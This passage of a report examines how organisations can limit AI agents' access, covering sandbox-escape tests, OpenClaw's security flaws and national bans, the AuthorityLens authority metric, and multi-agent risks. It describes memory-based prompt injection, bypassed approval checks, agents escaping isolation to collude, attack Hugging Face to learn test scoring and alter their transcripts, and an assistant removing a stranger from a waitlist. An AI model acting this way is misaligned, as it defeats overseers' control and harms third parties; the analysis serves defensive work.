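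A spending limit caps one kind of loss. If the procurement agent pays from an account that holds $500 and is not refilled automatically, an attacker can steal at most $500 from it. The bank or payment service has to enforce the limit, outside the agent's control. The limit doesn't prevent losses from a contract that the agent has altered, which could commit the organisation to far more than $500.

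### Whether newer models need less supervision

Broad access would be easier to defend if agents rarely misused it, and recent models behave better in some tests. For its November 2026 release, Anthropic tested whether models in a deliberately weakened sandbox would use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

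*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind, which gives a model a routine task in a weak sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. These rates are much higher than 3.1%, probably because they count any reach beyond the sandbox, even if the model did not misuse what it found. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, so the rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

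O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three simple measures: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, having auto mode check its actions, and giving it a way to report weaknesses in the sandbox. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

Despite the good results, Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because it voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a related measurement from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

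cheema's objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, not even whether it makes the model behave better or worse. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for real work. The error could also go the other way, since a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may be more reckless, as in the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

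Supervision may also get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them.

### Where broad access is easiest to defend

Broad access under supervision makes most sense when people can reverse the agent's work, when little is at stake and when the agent reads only trusted material. A coding agent that works on a saved copy of a team's project nearly meets these conditions. If it breaks something, the team can return to the saved version. The agent has no passwords for live systems, and colleagues wrote nearly everything it reads. Asking a person to approve each command would take more time than fixing most of the mistakes it prevented.

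How much harm an agent can do depends on everything it can reach, even when its task is trivial. Trusted material is also less common than it seems, since coding agents often download packages from strangers or read public bug reports.

The absence of one condition matters less if the others are strong. An agent that searches the public web for background reading constantly takes in untrusted text, but if it has no private data and cannot change anything important, a successful injection can do little more than produce a misleading summary. An agent that maintains a live database can stop a business for hours with one mistake, even if it reads only trusted instructions. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

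The procurement agent meets none of the conditions. Strangers write much of what it reads, its payments can be large, and a bank may be unable to recover money once a thief has moved it. Its owner could still let it search mail, contracts and delivery records freely and draft a reply to the vendor. But the agent would have to be unable to send anything out by itself, and an employee would have to check the bank details and release each payment.

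## The case for keeping agents off sensitive devices

An organisation can also ban agents from certain machines. This decision is separate from setting an agent's permissions, since an agent on a work computer may also be able to use the employee's files, logged-in sessions and network access. It can load add-ons written by strangers. It may send messages from the employee's accounts, and colleagues will assume the employee wrote them.

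Whoever approves an installation has to judge the machine as well as the agent. Supporters of restrictions think an agent could do so much harm on some machines that settings and supervision are not enough protection. In 2026, much of this argument was about one program, OpenClaw.

### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can clear an inbox, organise files, book a restaurant or check in for a flight. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under an earlier name. OpenAI hired him in February 2026, according to Reuters.

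Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and promotes the technology industry, examined OpenClaw in May. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) explains that OpenClaw by default has the privileges of the user account that installs it. Unless the user turns on its sandbox, the agent can open any file the user can, including the keys and session data that OpenClaw stores. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access.

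The agent also sends data outside the organisation during normal use. It usually relies on a model run by another company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and sends that company the user's messages, along with files and emails as context. An employee who asks the agent to summarise a contract may not realise that the other company receives the text.

When OpenClaw is connected to a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone who can post there, because it often treats whatever arrives through a connected channel as trusted and has no detailed permissions for individual users. A temporary worker could then direct an agent that has a finance officer's access.

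OpenClaw's long-term memory lets an attacker spread an injection over several messages. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and separately plants another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable by itself. When the user later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both and leaks the data. Restarting the program does not help, because the instructions remain in its memory.

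### Flaws and malicious add-ons

OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and IMDA notes that it had no extensive security testing before its release. By late April 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in it. Over 100 were rated "high" severity, and more than 10 were rated "critical", meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. The total is high partly because a popular open-source program attracts researchers who look for flaws.

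Many users also left the program open to attack. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026. It also warns that the default settings combine all conversations into one session. If two people share an installation, one may be able to see the other's files and keys.

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, many of which come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers but installed a program that steals data from Apple computers.

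Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives 335 malicious skills and a marketplace of more than 5,700, which would be about 6%, while UNU gives 12%. The counts may come from different dates, but detection is also unreliable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions with three scanning tools. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool, and 0.69% were flagged by all three.

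Users who avoid skills still face risk from other people's code. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a code package that many programs use, and released a malicious version. It reached computers running OpenClaw, and a security company found evidence that the code had run on some of them.

Versions of OpenClaw built by other developers can also have serious flaws. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55%) on one version, QClaw, succeeded. Attempts to collect credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time.

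### The March 2026 notices in China

OpenClaw became a craze in China in early 2026, and large technology companies released versions that were easier to install. On 11 March, news agencies reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had warned staff against installing it on office devices.

ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, relies on unnamed people who knew about the notices, and Reuters spoke to two more. Their accounts show that the organisations did not all receive the same instruction.

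| Instruction | Who reportedly received it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies | No OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that use the employer's network |
| Ban extended to relatives | Families of military personnel, according to one person | No OpenClaw, though the report does not say on which devices |
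| Prior approval | Staff at other organisations | Permission before any use |
| Reporting | Several agencies and enterprises | Telling superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal |
| Advice | Staff at one government agency, according to one of Reuters' sources | Nothing binding, but a warning about the risks and advice not to install it |

Reuters gives some support for the extension to phones. Its other source said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. Including phones has a security rationale, because a phone on the office network may be able to reach internal systems. The claim about military families comes from a single anonymous source. Reuters could not establish how widely the bans applied, and the ministries that both news agencies approached did not immediately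 comment.

The requirement to report existing installations covers agents that a ban on new ones would miss. An agent that an employee installed in February would still have its access in March, and any malicious skill would still be installed.

Officials elsewhere in China were promoting the same software. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Futian, another Shenzhen district, had just launched its own version for government work. A research centre under the city's health commission ran a training session that thousands attended. These local policies followed a national plan, "AI plus", to spread AI throughout the economy.

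The central government was also advising people on how to use OpenClaw. Through its vulnerability database, the industry ministry told users to run the latest official version with minimum permissions, and not to deploy it from an administrator account or turn off its logs. This advice implies that the government did not want to remove OpenClaw from the whole country. The strictest notices applied to people whose computers, or whose relatives' computers, might expose state or financial secrets.

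### What has changed since March

Later Chinese documents have mostly dealt with how to use agents safely. On 31 March the national cybersecurity standards body published a draft guide to installing, configuring, using and removing programs like OpenClaw, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). On 17 April the national computer emergency team published an advisory on secure deployment.

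On 8 May three central regulators jointly issued guidelines for developing and applying agents. The Hunan provincial government's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026) connects the guidelines to the growing number of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) notes that the central government also wants AI in wide use by 2027. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes further measures in July, including one on agents, as part of a move from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk. It is unclear whether the March notices are still in force.

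The OpenClaw craze in China had faded by September, and the United States now has more installations. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline mainly to the difficulty of setting up the program and the cost of the model it runs on. Since ordinary users had these reasons to lose interest, the decline is not evidence that the notices worked.

### A private employer's ban

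Kakao, the South Korean company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, restricted OpenClaw a month before the Chinese notices. A company representative quoted in *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) said the rule covered Kakao's internal network and work devices and was meant to protect its information assets. The internet companies Naver and Danggeun told their employees much the same.

Kakao's rule governed where OpenClaw could run. The company later let outside developers connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its public platform for agent tools, according to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw*. The platform's tools include Kakao's calendar and maps. This is consistent with the rule, because a customer who connects an agent to his own calendar does not give it access to Kakao's internal documents.

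A ban on one product can leave similar risks in place. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent that Meta had built for its staff posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information. An employer worried about what agents can reach would need a rule that also covers the agents it builds.

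### Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

Singapore's advice on where to use OpenClaw depends mainly on the machine and the data on it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the IMDA study, advises individuals not to install the open-source version on devices containing sensitive data. It also advises organisations to keep it out of mission-critical environments. Elsewhere they may use it with safeguards, such as separate credentials and human approval for payments. IMDA writes of autonomous agents that "the aim is not to avoid them".

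In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a process that has little value.

The two approaches sometimes lead to different advice. Suppose an employee wants to use an agent on a finance officer's laptop to summarise public news articles. The task is low-risk, so it meets the Five Eyes test as long as the agent's access is narrow, but Singapore would still advise against installing OpenClaw there. Suppose instead that a company wants an agent to pay suppliers from a dedicated computer. Singapore's advice does not rule this out if a person approves each payment and the system meets higher security standards. But paying suppliers is hard to describe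 as low-risk, so the Five Eyes agencies would presumably advise against it.

Singapore's restrictions are also narrower. They apply to the open-source form of OpenClaw, and IMDA accepts that business products with built-in identity management and policy enforcement may suit critical environments. The Five Eyes advice covers agents based on language models in general, but it also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, so it does not completely prohibit risky uses. The agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they recommend.

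### Where errors have physical effects

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps in a wastewater plant. A mistake there can injure people. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

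CISA and its partners would allow some AI. Small predictive models that detect unusual readings already run on some industrial controllers. Language models normally belong further from the controllers, on the business network, where they can work with data exported from the plant.

The guidance recommends that the plant push data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in. For example, a generator could send its temperature and vibration readings to a server on the business network. An AI system there might predict that the generator will fail within 30 days and recommend a repair. An engineer would check the recommendation against other instruments and decide whether to shut the generator down. An attacker who took over the AI system could send bad advice but could not operate the generator.

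Bad advice can still cause damage if the engineer follows it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and that false alarms can distract them. They want operators to keep practising those skills and to have a way to return to manual control or conventional automation.

Human oversight is less reliable when an AI system controls equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before the operator notices it. Conventional safety limits can take effect sooner. The case for restriction is therefore stronger here than for office computers, where an employee often has time to check a draft or a payment before it goes out.

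### Harm that nobody can undo

Leaks and sent messages are hard to undo, even with good backups. According to ThePrint, one OpenClaw user reported that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it gained access to iMessage. If an agent never runs on a device containing secrets, it cannot leak them from there.

Critics of a ban can argue that a separate machine gives the same protection and lets people keep the agent. IMDA recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud computer, and many people seem willing to pay for one. Asiae's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reported in February that the Mac mini was out of stock at major Korean online shops. Buyers regarded the small Apple computer as the best device for running OpenClaw ("Opeunkeullo" in Korean). A container, which separates programs on the same computer, is cheaper, but IMDA cautions that it may not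 isolate the agent well enough because the container shares parts of the computer's operating system.

A separate machine protects only the data that the agent cannot reach from it. If the finance officer logs the agent in to her usual mailbox from a Mac mini, the agent can read the same confidential mail as it could on her laptop. IMDA therefore recommends giving the agent its own accounts and data as well. An agent set up this way can research a supplier or draft a report, but it cannot find out why a particular invoice is unpaid unless somebody gives it the records. A separate machine is a better choice than a ban for many tasks, but it helps much less when the task depends on sensitive data.

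### Duties to other people

An individual may reasonably accept the risk an agent poses to his own files, but a bank employee has no right to accept that risk for customers' records, because a leak would harm the customers and they have not agreed to the risk. The same applies to a doctor's patients or a company's suppliers.

An alert from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that harmed a stranger while reserving gym classes for its user. It changed bookings in the gym's system to get classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

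The best objection is that restrictions also have drawbacks, some of which affect other people, such as customers who wait longer for answers if employees have to search every record by hand. Organisations already let staff and outside suppliers handle personal data, although both make mistakes, because their duty is to take reasonable care, not to avoid all risk. If an agent saved each of 1,000 employees one hour a week, a ban would take up 1,000 hours of staff time every week to prevent a breach that might never happen.

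The size of the real savings is uncertain. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) credits the district's version of OpenClaw with "impressive efficiency", but the article appeared on a government website within a week of the launch. The employer also receives most of the savings while customers bear much of the risk, which is a reason to restrict agents more tightly on machines that hold other people's data than on those that hold only the employer's.

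A device ban might not have helped the gym's other customer. The agent caused the harm through the gym's booking system, which it could presumably have reached with the user's login from any computer. Duties to third parties therefore also require limits on what an agent may do through websites and other services, wherever it runs.

### Software that nobody can fully inspect

An organisation would normally want to know what a program does before approving it for a sensitive machine. An agent's behaviour is difficult to know in advance because it depends on a model whose reasoning is hard to examine and on text the agent has not yet read. CISA and its partners note that this opacity complicates audits, and consider it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial systems. The disagreement among the ClawHub scanners suggests that even the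 add-ons are hard to check.

By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears on every restart, so evidence of an incident can disappear before anyone looks for it.

Defenders of OpenClaw can point out that its code is public, unlike that of most commercial software. Organisations also trust employees without being able to inspect their thoughts. They limit what employees can access and check their work, and they could do the same with an agent. IMDA recommends testing these limits directly, for example by asking the agent to open a file it should not be able to read.

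This answer works fairly well when the limits are outside the agent and the tests cover the routes that matter. It works less well on an ordinary work computer, where the user's account can reach too much for anyone to test every route. Making the code public does not solve the problem either, because nobody can tell from the code what the model will do with a malicious email.

### Safeguards that are still immature

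The Five Eyes agencies mention immature standards and gaps in security tools for agents. IMDA notes that developers are still working on common protocols for giving agents detailed permissions based on their role. An organisation that waits may be able to install a safer product later, without having tested the early ones on its own devices.

However, safeguards improve partly because people use the software and report what goes wrong. Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, urged caution after trying OpenClaw but also wanted people to "test and build as much as we can". OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by 27 April, many of them presumably in response to such reports. Newer versions such as Nvidia's NemoClaw are meant to be more secure. A ban based on flaws in the February version could easily remain in place after those flaws are fixed.

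This objection supports experiments on machines where failure does little harm, but it is a poor reason to experiment on a bank's work computers, since developers can learn about most flaws without exposing real customers. Products sold as safer also need checking. Perplexity, an AI company, promoted its agents as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw, but one of them runs on the user's Mac and can access local files, so installing it raises many of the same questions.

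The agencies present their caution as temporary. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes a passage that ties it to the state of security practices, evaluation methods and standards. An employer that takes the same view needs a way to decide when to end its ban, and IMDA's tests could be a starting point. In one, the tester asks the agent to "clean up the folder" and checks whether it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. The employer would have to repeat the tests after major updates, because the updated agent may behave differently from the version that passed.

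## Does adding agents divide authority or copy it?

An employer that allows agents on its machines may try to make them safer by using several instead of one. This helps only if the agents divide the authority the single agent had, rather than each getting a copy of it.

The number of agents and their job titles do not show whether a system divides authority or copies it. AuthorityLens, a method that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, starts with a list of sensitive things the system could do and then works out who would have to take part in each.

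### Who has to take part

Chen and colleagues introduce the method with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome they examine is the money reaching the client's account. In bank A, a case handler deals with the client but has no access to payments, so nobody in the system can pay. In bank B, the case handler can pay directly. In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one. Either could be a person or an AI agent.

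A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of one or more principals who can bring about an outcome but could not if any member dropped out. Bank A has no such coalition for the payment. In bank B, the case handler forms one alone. A group of the case handler and a colleague is not minimal, because the case handler can make the payment without the colleague. In bank C, the only minimal sufficient coalition is the case handler and the reviewer.

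An outcome can have several minimal coalitions. If bank B hired a second case handler with the same access, each handler alone would be a minimal coalition.

The researchers fix a list of outcomes, find the coalitions for each, and calculate three measures:

- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority separation is the size of the smallest coalition for an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
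- Principal authority is how much a single principal can do, with less credit for outcomes that need other principals too.

For a principal p and a list of n outcomes, principal authority is

a(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x),

where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, and 0 if it has no necessary part in any coalition.

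If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the case handler scores 0 in bank A, 1 in bank B and 1/2 in bank C. If bank B has two case handlers, both score 1. The scores need not add up to 1, because adding a second case handler doesn't reduce what the first can do.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Their list had 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, reading a credentials file or deploying a new version of an application. They studied the programs' source code and ran experiments with invented data and credentials. The 13 configurations are the programs' permission modes, some with an extra reviewing model.

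| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval or Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
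| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the user approves the more sensitive actions. The assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, and two are impossible. Its principal authority is therefore

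(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

The user takes part only in the 279 reviewed outcomes and scores (279/2) / 599 = 0.233.

Full Access lets the assistant bring about only two more outcomes, a password change and a group activation, which is fewer than the name suggests. The larger effect is that the assistant can now bring about every outcome alone, up from 53%, so someone who switches to Full Access is mostly giving up the power to veto its actions.

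OpenCode's Plan mode, which restricts the built-in file editor but not the shell, gives the agent the same authority as Build mode. The same 537 outcomes are possible in both modes, the agent can bring about all of them without help, and the user's principal authority is zero.

Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Taking this one tool away from one agent changed what the system could do far more than any change of reviewer did. Engineers who would rather restrict one agent than add more can cite this result.

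Model review in Gemini leaves the number of possible outcomes unchanged but requires a second model to approve almost all of them. In Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user anything, turning on the reviewer lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

### Copies and checks

Chen and colleagues distinguish replication, in which a new agent can do what an existing one could already do, from separation, in which an outcome now requires both agents. Replication leaves the first agent's score unchanged, and separation lowers it.

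The helper agents that these programs start often have as much authority as the main agent. A child agent in Codex inherits its parent's permissions and has the same score, 0.764 or 1.000 depending on the mode. OpenCode's Explore helper, which looks through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it too can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's helpers vary more. Generalist matches the main assistant wherever the shell is available, while Investigator can only read and scores 0.115 without model review. A third helper, which answers questions about the program, scores zero.

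A reviewing agent can also duplicate some of the authority of the agent it reviews. In Codex's "Approve for me" mode, a model called Guardian replaces the user as reviewer, and 279 outcomes require its approval. Guardian can also bring about 134 other outcomes without the assistant, 104 of which involve only reading. The assistant could already bring about all 134 alone, so Guardian is another agent that an attacker could use to cause them.

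The same calculation helps with the procurement agent. Suppose the list has only two outcomes, changing a contract and releasing a payment. Both are possible in each of these designs:

| Design | Average principals needed | Each agent's principal authority |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both permissions | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents, each with both permissions | 1 | 1 |
| One agent for contracts and another for payments | 1 | 1/2 |
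| Two agents that must both agree to either action | 2 | 1/2 |

The three-agent design copies authority without dividing it. The last two designs give each agent the same score but limit an attacker differently. In the third, an attacker who takes over the payment agent can release payments but cannot control the contracts. In the fourth, taking over one agent lets him do neither. An organisation can limit the damage from a failure by giving its agents different jobs, but it needs joint approval to prevent one captured agent from making any payment.

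The result also depends on how the organisation lists outcomes. If it counted "change a contract and then pay under it" as one outcome, the third design would need two principals for that outcome.

### What the measures leave out

AuthorityLens measures what an agent could do, not how often it would do it or how much harm would follow. It counts reading a file as much as deploying software, though an organisation could give more weight to the outcomes it fears. The results apply to particular versions of the three programs, so updating the programs could change the results.

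The researchers may have missed some routes to an outcome. Finding another route could only raise their estimate of a system's authority or lower their estimate of how many principals it needs, so they treat the first estimate as a minimum and the second as a maximum.

They did find ways around some approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, which they reported privately to the developers. Codex's sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside its workspace without approval. OpenCode had no sandbox behind its check, so an agent that got around the check could act without the user's approval. An approval step is therefore more reliable when the operating system also limits what the agent can reach.

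A more serious limitation is that every reviewer counts as a full principal, however careless. Gemini's Default mode with model review needs 2.84 principals on average, but one of them is a user, who may approve a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Counting this way also assumes that a reviewing model is independent of the model it reviews and that agents have no hidden ways to work together.

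### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

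The agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software through the same internal service. That service was not designed to keep its users' activity apart, and agents began leaving messages for one another there. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board. By 13 July, agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. METR found that together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

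OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating began in training, where some models learn to delegate work to other agents, and carried over to tasks the models were supposed to do alone.

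When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July to fix a security problem, it cleared an earlier message board without realising how important it was, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

Separation of duty works among employees partly because anyone who looks for an accomplice risks being refused and reported. These agents had little trouble finding accomplices. An organisation that relies on two agents to check each other should not assume that either would report the other.

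The circumstances were unusual. The models had reduced safeguards, the task was hacking, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent that pays invoices has less reason to look for help. Most of the agents in the test never joined the board. METR's account is also incomplete, because it covers only part of July and its investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Still, the incident shows that separate sandboxes do not guarantee that agents stay separate when the sandboxes share a service the agents can write to.

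OpenAI has responded by creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning.

### How a compromise travels through ordinary work

Agents can also affect one another without trying to. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested personal assistants that had private memories and couldn't message each other. They were connected only through their users, who exchanged reports and other files and asked their assistants to read or write them. The study simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each, and placed malicious instructions in a single document.

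The share of assistants that ended up with the attacker's goal in memory averaged 38% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% for Kimi K2.6, 85% for GPT-OSS-120B and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three malicious documents, the share reached 60–80% even for GPT-5.6 Luna. Clearing an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the infected documents were still circulating. In one run, a single document caused 22 of the 30 infections.

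The researchers developed the attack separately for each model, and every assistant in a simulation ran on the same model. The attack might spread less in an organisation that uses a mixture of models. The attack took much more work to develop for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost.

One simple defence is an allowlist of approved sites, which would block the main version of the attack because it needed the assistants to contact an outside service. Another is a program that screens new memories for instructions from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. OpenClaw, which the assistants ran on, uses neither defence by default.

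Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found a weaker effect in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They gave one agent in a team of six coding agents an idea and told it to persuade the others. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the idea that AI should dominate people, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not.

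Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass it on. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The researchers call the threat "real but currently limited". The two studies suggest that spread depends heavily on which agents can reach each other and what they have been told to distrust. An organisation can control both.

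Discussion among agents is a poor substitute for these controls. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied group discussions in which attackers tried to win over the other agents, and compared what the agents said publicly with the answers they gave in private. Private adoption of the attackers' position levelled off at 31% to 76%, depending on the model, and most of it happened within four rounds. The discussion transcript revealed only about a third of the affected turns. If an organisation lets its agents debate a payment before they vote on it, one compromised agent could influence several votes, and a person reading the debate might not notice.

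### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A reviewer adds protection only if it catches errors that the first agent missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies a standard result from machine learning to code review. The chance that two reviewers both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4% of errors. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model share their training, so the share of errors they both miss is likely to fall between these figures.

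In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to measure this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Reviews by the same model also overlapped more. Both reviews found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37–46% when the models differed.

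The improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from it being a different model from the original. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing itself. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

Buying models from two companies does not make their errors independent either. Song cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

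*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how review affects the final program. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
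|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's review of its own work was useful, but Claude's review of its own work fixed three programs and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three programs and broke 13.

GPT-5.5 could do this damage because, as the reviewer, it could rewrite the code and its version was final. In AuthorityLens's terms, a reviewer that can rewrite the work also holds the writer's authority. If GPT-5.5 could only have accepted or rejected each program, it might have rejected some correct ones, but it could not have replaced them with faulty ones.

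Both studies looked at mistakes made without an attacker involved. Shared weaknesses probably matter more against an attacker, who can keep adjusting a malicious invoice until it deceives the model that both agents run on.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Critics of dividing work among agents also argue that it makes errors hard to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that fragmented logs can make it difficult to assign responsibility or show that the organisation followed the rules. Agents may start further agents or pass work down long chains that their operators cannot see. The logs can also be so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

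Agents may also interfere with the records. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false output as a result, although METR saw this only on a small scale. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

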